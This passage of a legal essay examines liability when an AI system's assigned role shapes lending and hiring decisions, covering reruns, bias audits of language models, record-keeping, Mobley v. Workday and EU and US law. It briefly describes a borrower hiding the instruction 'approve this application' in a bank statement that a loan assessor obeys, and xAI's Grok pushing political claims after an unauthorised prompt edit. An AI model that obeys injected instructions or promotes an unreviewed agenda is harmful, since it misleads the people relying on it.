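In its cautious role, the system refused 475 people, of whom it would have approved 275, or 58 per cent, in its helpful role. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so any of the 475 might argue that 58 per cent is enough, but the same argument would also succeed for the 200 people whom the system refused in both roles. Courts are wary of deciding one person's case from a group average, and here they rarely need to, because an expert can rerun the person's own file.

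The self-employed applicant who asked for $12,000 got 6 approvals in 100 runs under the cautious role and 90 under the helpful one, so she can say with some confidence that the role made the difference. Another applicant might get 45 approvals under the cautious role and 55 under the helpful one. If the bank refused him under the cautious role, he too would probably have been approved under the helpful one. But he would have had almost as good a chance if the bank had rerun the system under the cautious role, so the role mattered less than luck in his case.

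Even the first applicant has proved only that the role affected her, not that the bank broke the law by using it.

### Changing the name instead of the role

Researchers use correspondence experiments to test whether the model reacts to an applicant's race or sex, changing only the details that suggest those traits. The method predates language models. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

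Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied the method to eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*. They obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public-records request and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They changed names, pronouns and titles to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities chosen at random, since some colleges suggest race or gender. The models read the résumé and a transcript of the interview, then rated the candidate from 1 ("Definitely would not hire") to 5.

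On average, the models rated women slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates slightly higher than white ones. Gaebler and colleagues calculate that these gaps correspond to differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates, with the largest differences at the highest pass marks. The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts, removed the interviews, or told the models to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. They suspect that developers' efforts to correct bias during training caused it.

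An ordinary impact ratio would not have shown this. Such ratios compare groups' selection rates, as the four-fifths rule does, and since 2023 New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools to report them. The first version of the study, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), calculated them for GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applications. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed at a higher rate than white applicants. When a 4 was enough, white applicants passed at a higher rate, and when a 3 was enough, the rates were almost equal.

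The ratios were imprecise because the groups were small. About 80 of the applicants were Hispanic and 312 were white, and 23 per cent of all applicants scored a 5. If both groups had that same chance of a 5, luck alone could easily put the ratio anywhere between about 0.64 and 1.57. A larger sample would make the ratios more precise, but the applicants in one group may still have been better qualified. Changing the names on the same application avoids both problems because it compares each candidate with an otherwise identical one.

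But a model can pass the name test and still treat groups unequally. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the applications, the impact ratios hardly changed. Software could still predict race and gender accurately from what was left, so a bank can't prove that its model ignores race just by showing that it ignores names.

The exact model and task matter too. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured minority candidates, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured white ones. The two studies used different applications and questions, and possibly different versions of the model. Repeating the earlier audit exactly is already difficult, because Anthropic has retired all five Claude models that it tested from its own platforms. The researchers used them through Amazon, which sets its own retirement dates.

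Neither study compared roles, so our bank's expert would have to test each name under both roles. If applicants lose 6 points when the name is changed under the cautious role and 1 point under the helpful one, the cautious role has increased the effect of race on the model's decisions by 5 points.

### How long must businesses keep the records?

| Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| US consumer-credit applications | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant |
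| US investment advisers' written advice | Five years from the end of the financial year |
| US brokers' business communications | Three years |
| Logs of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Six months, from December 2027 |

Regulation B requires a lender to keep the application and any other "written or recorded information used in evaluating" it. The prompt arguably fits that description, because the model received it together with the file. The bank could reply that the phrase means only information about the applicant. She has five years to sue under ECOA, but the bank may lawfully delete her file almost three years before that period ends, unless it learns of an investigation or a lawsuit.

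The adviser and broker rules clearly cover a chat in which a model recommends a fund. They apply less clearly to the system prompt, because the firm never sends it to the client. A firm that keeps the conversation but deletes the prompt may therefore comply with the rules and still be unable to explain its advice.

Under *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), high-risk systems in the EU will have to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The article does not list prompts among these events, but the logs must help identify substantial modifications. A change of role can be one, so a log that omitted the role would be hard to defend. Under *Article 26* (European Commission), deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and financial institutions must keep them with their other regulatory records. Someone who learns about the role only after a year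 of refusals may find that the older logs have been deleted.

### Who can obtain them?

Supervisors can ask a bank for its records without going to court, but they generally keep what they find confidential. An applicant in the EU can use the GDPR to request a copy of her own data, which should include her file and probably the model's assessment of her. She can use this to test her own case, but she cannot obtain the other applicants' files she would need to measure the gap between groups.

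American courts offer much more through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The federal rules let a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information, so an applicant's lawyer has a good basis for requesting both the prompt and a rerun. If the vendor holds the prompt, the lawyer can subpoena it. But she must first file a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible, and she probably does not know then that the system has a role. Statistics from public mortgage data, or refusals of several similar applicants, may provide enough facts.

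A company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it loses them and nothing can replace them, a federal court can order steps to repair the harm. The court can also tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. A product manager who overwrote the old prompt last spring, when no one expected a dispute, would not have had that intent. An applicant's lawyer should therefore write to the bank early, asking it to preserve the prompts and to run the disputed files through the model before retiring it.

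The bank may already have run this test. ECOA protects the results of a lender's voluntary "self-test" from disclosure if the lender designed the test specifically to check compliance and it creates information that is not in the loan files. A rerun with changed names seems to qualify, but a test to find the most profitable role would not. The lender also has to correct any likely violation it finds. The original records are not protected, so the applicant's expert can run the test again.

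### Who has to prove it?

In an American disparate-treatment case, the burden of persuading the court that the bank discriminated stays with the applicant throughout. European equality law is more favourable to her. Under the Race Equality Directive, once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the bank must prove that there was none.

Secrecy about the role can help her reach that point. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less than men on average, and its pay system was so opaque that they could not find out why. The CJEU held that if women showed that their average pay was lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected a software engineer without giving her an interview or a reason. The Court held that she had no right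 to see the company's file on the successful candidate, but that a refusal to disclose any information was one of the facts a court could consider in deciding whether to presume discrimination.

A bank's silence alone may not be enough to shift the burden of proof. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that claimants must first prove facts from which a court could infer discrimination. Once they have, the bank must rebut that presumption, and missing records make this harder. It would want to rerun the files and show that the role had no unequal effect, but it cannot do so if it deleted the prompt or let the model be retired before testing it. The burden shifts only in discrimination cases, so this rule would not help a customer who claims only that an AI in a sales-oriented role gave her bad advice.

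### Are reruns too artificial?

The rerun shows that the decisions depend on the role, even if the bank never used the helpful role. A bank might object that this makes the comparison hypothetical, which is a reason to test other baselines too. But courts often have to consider what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, and they can seldom repeat the event with one thing changed, as the rerun does.

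Changing names is more open to criticism than changing the role, because an edited file may contradict itself or look like a test. The expert can check for this by asking the model to identify the applicant's race and sex, as Gaebler and colleagues did. In most cases, more than 90 per cent of the answers matched what the researchers intended. A role test avoids this problem because it uses real files, unedited.

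Reruns also leave out the loan officers, who may reverse some of the model's refusals. If the claim concerns final decisions, the expert should include the officers' review, for example by giving officers a random sample of recommendations from each role without saying which role produced each one.

The bank may also refuse to disclose the prompt because it is a trade secret. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the whole prompt, but a weak objection to rerunning the files. American judges routinely restrict access to confidential documents to lawyers and experts, and European courts can examine a claimed secret themselves, as the CJEU required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The applicant may not need to read the whole prompt, since a neutral expert could run the files on the bank's own system and give both sides only the wording of the role and the number of decisions that changed.

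## Who is responsible for the choice of role?

When an assigned role leads to an unlawful refusal, courts and regulators will nearly always look first to the business that made the decision, even if another company wrote the role. It is less certain that they can also hold the software's vendor responsible. The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns hiring software. *The risks of the Workday AI lawsuit for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that scores of banks use Workday's personnel software, so they have a direct interest in the case as employers. The case is not about assigned roles, but the judge has distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision, and software acting in an assigned role does not fit neatly into either category.

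### *Mobley v. Workday*

Employers use Workday's platform to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and got none of them. One rejection reached him at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like one he was already doing as a contractor for the same company. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging intentional discrimination by race and age, and disparate impact by race, age and disability.

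Federal employment law covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 12 July 2024) allowed much of the amended case to proceed. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Judge Lin held that a vendor can be an agent, and liable in its own right, if employers hand it work they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself and Workday only screened him.

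She was also concerned about a gap in the law. At the hearing, she asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. The same problem could arise if a vendor assigned the system a role that favors certain colleges, in a locked prompt that employers cannot read.

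Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed. He argued that Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, but Judge Lin followed earlier appeals decisions in holding that knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. He can ask to revive these claims if evidence of intent emerges. The disparate-impact claims survived because so many rejections by such different employers, some sent in the middle of the night, made it plausible that the software was the common cause.

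The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued by Judge Lin on 16 May, let Mobley invite other people to join the age claim. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since 24 September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, but that figure counts applications rather than people and includes many outside the collective's definition. Workday can ask the court to break up the collective once the two sides have exchanged more evidence. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the court ruled in July 2025 that the collective included people assessed by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired,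 and in December it approved a plan for notifying members.

There were four more rulings by the middle of 2026:

- On 6 March, Judge Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination statute, as HR Dive (2026) reported. She dismissed the plaintiffs' California claims and one woman's disability claim but let them try again. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up the order's effect as "not much, carry on".
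- On 29 May, another judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. She found that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*.
- On 22 June, Judge Lin allowed the rewritten California and disability claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that she also dismissed a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and struck out a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add them.
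- In early July, Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported that Workday could not appeal immediately on the age claim, because an appeal would not bring the case closer to an end.

None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Workday's defence and the law of agency

Workday denies the claims. It told HR Dive that its tools do not make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that the technology looks only at job qualifications. The last point is a weak answer to a disparate-impact claim, because a neutral qualification can still exclude one group more than another. The point about control is stronger, because employers can turn the AI features off or ignore their results.

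Workday has also cited *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision against deferring to agencies, to argue that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims for age, although the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has long recognised their right to do so. Judge Lin rejected this argument in March because the precedent she followed had not depended on deference. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) answers a broader version of the argument, that vendors should no longer be liable at all now that the EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring.

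Chang argues that a vendor's liability as an agent never depended on the EEOC. Congress left the word "agent" undefined. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that such words normally carry their common-law meaning, which judges have developed over many cases. American legal scholars summarise that meaning in the *Restatement of Agency*, which defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control, with that person's consent. *Loper Bright* requires courts to find the best reading of a statute's text, so Chang argues that it leads them back to this definition.

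This part of the argument is convincing, because Judge Lin's 2024 order relies on the statutes' wording and earlier cases, not on EEOC guidance. The requirement of control is harder to meet. An employer cannot see or direct how Workday's software weighs a candidate. Chang replies that an unused right of control is enough, and that employers have one because they can reconfigure the tool, audit it, override it or end the contract. But a business can end its contract with almost any supplier, such as its electricity company, and that does not make the supplier its agent.

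Chang also finds strong support in the agreement among Judge Lin, Mobley's lawyers and California's civil-rights regulator, whose October 2025 rules define an agent in similar terms. This agreement is weaker evidence than Chang suggests, because the regulator finished its rules and the lawyers wrote their latest complaint after Judge Lin's order, so both could have drawn on it.

### Does a customer-written role let the vendor off?

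Judge Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and then removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its software only applies the employer's criterion. Workday's software allegedly does more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way", since it recommends some candidates and rejects others. In 2025, the District Court added that the collective excludes people screened only on criteria the employer selected, even if the employer used Workday to screen them.

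Suppose an employer types "You are a demanding recruiter" into a vendor's screening product. Software can't apply "demanding" by rote, so the model has to decide what a demanding recruiter would object to. Asaad and colleagues found that models can respond very differently to the same role. This weakens the argument a vendor could make that the software merely carried out the employer's words.

Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature is a closer comparison than the spreadsheet. It extracts the skills from the employer's job posting and the applicant's résumé, then rates the match from "strong" to "low". Although the employer writes the posting, Judge Lin thought that a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation. A role is similar because the customer writes it and the vendor's product interprets it for each applicant. If a product already evaluates applicants, letting customers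 write the role probably does not make it comparable to a spreadsheet.

The vendor has a better argument when the customer's text is close to a fixed rule, such as "Reject anyone without a nursing licence", because any competent product would then reject nearly the same people. The same is true when someone working for the customer actually makes each decision. Chang compares *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in which a journalist chose the prompt, read ChatGPT's answer and soon realised it was false. On Chang's view, the journalist remained the decision-maker. A recruiter who asks a chatbot for comments on five résumés and then reads them all is in a similar position, but one who follows the chatbot's ranking without reading the résumés has delegated the decision.

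Writing the system's role may strengthen the case that the vendor is an agent of whoever writes it. The *Restatement* treats the right to give interim instructions as part of a principal's control over an agent. An interim instruction such as "Be more demanding this month" is a much better example of control than the right to cancel a contract.

Even if the vendor is an agent, it can argue that the customer's wording caused the disparity. Judge Lin left a similar issue, how far employers' preferences and not Workday's algorithms drive any unequal effect, for a later stage. Reruns could help to answer it. Suppose the employer tests its role on two vendors' products and measures the gap between two groups' rates of recommendation:

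| Product | No role | "Demanding recruiter" |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 2 points | 12 points |
| Vendor B | 2 points | 3 points |

The large gap resulted from the combination of the employer's wording and Vendor A's product, so a court would have no obvious reason to excuse either party. Vendor A can correctly say that its product was nearly neutral until the employer added the role, but the employer is also right that the same words did little harm in Vendor B's product.

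### Five people who might set the bank's role

Now suppose that our bank refuses someone a personal loan, that the refusal is unlawful, and that the system's role contributed to it. The likely responsibility depends on who set the role:

| Who set the role | Regulators look to | Courts look to | Under the contracts | How certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer, by default | The bank | The bank | The bank bears most losses | Very, for the bank |
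| The vendor, in a template | The bank, then the vendor | The bank, perhaps the vendor | Depends on the vendor's promises | Very for the bank, little for the vendor |
| The bank | The bank | The bank | The bank bears the loss | Very |
| An employee, without approval | The bank, perhaps a manager | The bank, with rare exceptions | The bank can discipline the employee | Fairly |
| A customer | The bank, if its system obeyed | Depends on the service and the customer's honesty | Terms can forbid manipulation but not remove legal protections | Moderately |

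If the bank assigns no role, the model answers as the developer's default assistant. The bank still chose to use that assistant for lending, and credit law applies to a lender whatever software it uses. The developer may not know that the bank uses its model for loans. Chang considers the publisher of an open-weight model outside agency law when an employer runs its own copy, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher. The law is less clear when the developer hosts the model, since its computers produce every answer, but the bank has bought a general service rather than a lending decision. The developer's position would be weaker if it advertised the model for assessing borrowers.

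A vendor that sells a ready-made "cautious loan officer" is more exposed. American bank supervisors can examine banks' service providers, and the CFPB has powers over service providers in consumer finance. Regulation B defines a creditor to include anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions, which is close to Judge Lin's reasoning about hiring, but whether a software vendor fits that definition is unsettled. Since July 2026, a claim under Regulation B also requires intentional discrimination, the part of Mobley's case that failed. Regulation B excuses a participant from another creditor's violation if it had no reasonable notice of the practice, so a vendor that never tests its template might be safer than one that does. A job candidate rejected by the same vendor's "demanding recruiter" has more legal options than a rejected loan applicant, because employment law still allows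 disparate-impact claims.

When the bank writes the role itself, it is unlikely to be able to shift liability to the vendor. The vendor's contract will probably exclude claims that arise from a customer's changes. In the EU, the bank may also take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the AI Act. The vendor might still share liability if its product reacted to ordinary wording as badly as Vendor A's did, especially if it had encouraged customers to write their own roles.

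An employee's unapproved edit does little to excuse the company, as an incident at xAI shows. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI, someone had edited Grok's prompt without authorisation on 14 May so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. The edit broke company policy and bypassed xAI's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

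This account comes from xAI itself, which did not name the person. Even if the account is complete, xAI could have had each of the promised controls in place before the incident. A bank that gave the same explanation for a night of unlawful loan refusals would have to explain why one person acting alone could change a lending prompt.

The applicants refused that night would have the same rights as anyone else, because a business is generally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, even against instructions. The exceptions are narrow. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a supermarket was not liable when an employee with a grudge against it published his colleagues' payroll data. The same might be true of a bank employee who sabotages the prompt out of spite. But an employee who makes the prompt stricter to reduce defaults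 is doing the bank's work, even if badly, so the bank would generally be liable.

A customer can set a role only if the bank lets her text influence the model. If an investment client tells the bank's AI adviser to "act like an aggressive trader", the bank must still recommend investments that are suitable for her. It cannot avoid this duty by having her agree that she uses custom roles at her own risk, because the US Investment Advisers Act voids agreements to waive compliance with it.

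A borrower who hides the words "approve this application" in a bank statement is trying to deceive the bank, and cannot fairly complain if the bank later withdraws the offer. A supervisor would still want to know why the loan assessor followed the hidden instruction.

### Usage policies and indemnities

Developers try to settle some of these questions in their terms. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, employment and insurance without human review. A bank that let a model refuse loans with no employee involved would break that rule, whatever role it had assigned the model, and could lose access to it. A rejected applicant is not a party to the contract, so she usually could not enforce the policy, but her lawyer could cite it as evidence that the bank had been warned.

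An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain legal claims. Developers' standard indemnities mostly cover copyright and other intellectual property claims, so they would not cover a discrimination case. Vendors' promises vary more. Chang notes that Workday, which has more than 10,000 customers, negotiates indemnities with them. Chang sees this as the right way to share the cost, because the law makes whoever really decides liable and the contract can then shift the cost to another party. In *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, Fellows (2026) advises employers to review what their vendors promise about bias testing, indemnities and audits.

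Contracts often cap these indemnities at a year's fees. If our bank pays its vendor $200,000 a year and settles a case for $2.5 million, the amount the lender Earnest settled for, it would recover less than a tenth of the settlement. A court might also refuse to enforce the indemnity. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court did not let a property company make its architect cover the cost of violating housing and disability laws, because that would weaken the company's reason to obey them. A different appeals court allowed a similar contract claim over disability law violations in *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM* (2017). Neither case involved software, so a bank cannot be sure which approach a court would take.

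For an assigned role, the vendor's test results and notice of changes may be more useful to the bank than an indemnity, because they could help it avoid the unlawful refusals.

### Personal responsibility in the United Kingdom

Under Britain's senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When a bank breaks a regulatory rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager personally, but only if it proves that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The regime does not mention roles assigned to AI systems, but if the executive responsible for consumer lending let a product manager publish untested prompts, the regulator would have clear grounds to investigate whether the executive had taken reasonable steps.

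Buying the role from a vendor would not end the executive's responsibility. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised a supplier properly before moving its customers to a new computer system. The move, in 2018, left many customers unable to use their accounts. An executive who accepts a vendor's assurance that its "cautious" role is fair, without asking for the tests, takes a similar risk.

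The regime gives managers a personal reason to care about the choice of role, but it does not compensate an applicant, who still has to bring her claim against the bank.

### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people. It would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026, then in May replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027.

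The new law drops the general duty of care and mainly requires disclosure. Developers, a term that includes vendors, must give deployers documentation about a system's intended uses and limitations. Deployers must tell people when an automated system materially influences decisions about matters such as loans and jobs. After an unfavourable decision, deployers must explain the system's part in it and let the person correct her data and ask for human review. The state's attorney general enforces these duties, and individuals cannot sue under them.

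Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new law has courts divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault. That suits an assigned role well, because a vendor would probably bear more of the liability for its own template, and a bank more for text it wrote. It is unclear how a court would divide liability in the case of Vendor A.

### Why the EU's product rules do not cover a refused loan

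The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, even without proof of fault. It explicitly includes software and AI systems, and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. An applicant who was refused a loan because of a vendor's defective role might therefore expect compensation from the vendor.

She will probably not get it under the directive, because the directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that she does not use for professional purposes. She might have a claim if the bank's app erased her family photographs, but if the bank refuses her a loan and she borrows elsewhere at a higher rate, her loss is purely financial. The EU states in the directive's preamble that pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and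 discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability. An applicant who became clinically depressed after a refusal would have suffered a harm the directive covers, but she would have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused her illness.

The directive does not affect other claims, so she can still seek compensation under national discrimination law, or under the GDPR if the bank mishandled her data.

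A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have done more to help an applicant who could not see the prompt. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so that October. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

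### Deployer alone, or shared responsibility?

There is a good case for making the deployer responsible for every role. Our bank chooses to use the system, profits from the loans and can stop using the role at any time. The applicant knows the bank's name, but may never learn which vendor or developer was involved. If she had to sue all of them, each could blame the others' part of the configuration, and she would have to pay legal costs while they argued. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal spared a customer this problem by holding the airline responsible for its own chatbot. The bank is also the only party with evidence of which of its borrowers repaid.

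Many deployers cannot test a role properly, which is the weakness of this approach. Suppose a small bank has 60 applicants in each of two groups and approves 70 per cent of one and 60 per cent of the other. The formula used earlier for the gap between two groups gives a *z* of only about 1.1, so chance could easily explain the difference. A vendor that pools the results of 50 such banks has 3,000 applicants in each group, and the same gap gives a *z* of about 8. The small bank could rerun invented files under different names, but that would not show whether the role selects people who repay.

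Testing by the vendor also avoids repeated work. If a full test of a template costs $50,000 and 200 banks each run one, they spend $10 million in total. If the vendor runs it once and each bank spends $5,000 on a local check, the total is $1.05 million.

But a vendor that can test its product might not share the results. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously, yet the May 2026 ruling let it withhold its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs as privileged. Privilege is legitimate because companies would ask their lawyers for less advice if opponents could read it. But it also lets the company with the best evidence about its tools rely on having tested them without showing the results. A bank that wants a vendor's test data should therefore get a contractual right to it before buying the product.

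Sharing liability has drawbacks too. A vendor that is liable for every customer's wording may lock all the roles, including those that a bank wants to correct. Developers are even further removed from the choice of role, and it would be hard to justify making them liable for a lending role that they neither wrote nor advertised. They can reasonably test common occupational roles and publish how much those roles change a model's judgments.

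On balance, the applicant should be able to hold the bank responsible for any role, and the vendor should also be liable for roles that it writes, recommends or invites customers to write. The bank could then recover part of the cost from the vendor, in a fairer dispute than one between the vendor and a rejected applicant. Existing American law partly achieves this for job applicants, if Judge Lin's view of agency survives an appeal, but does much less for people seeking personal loans.
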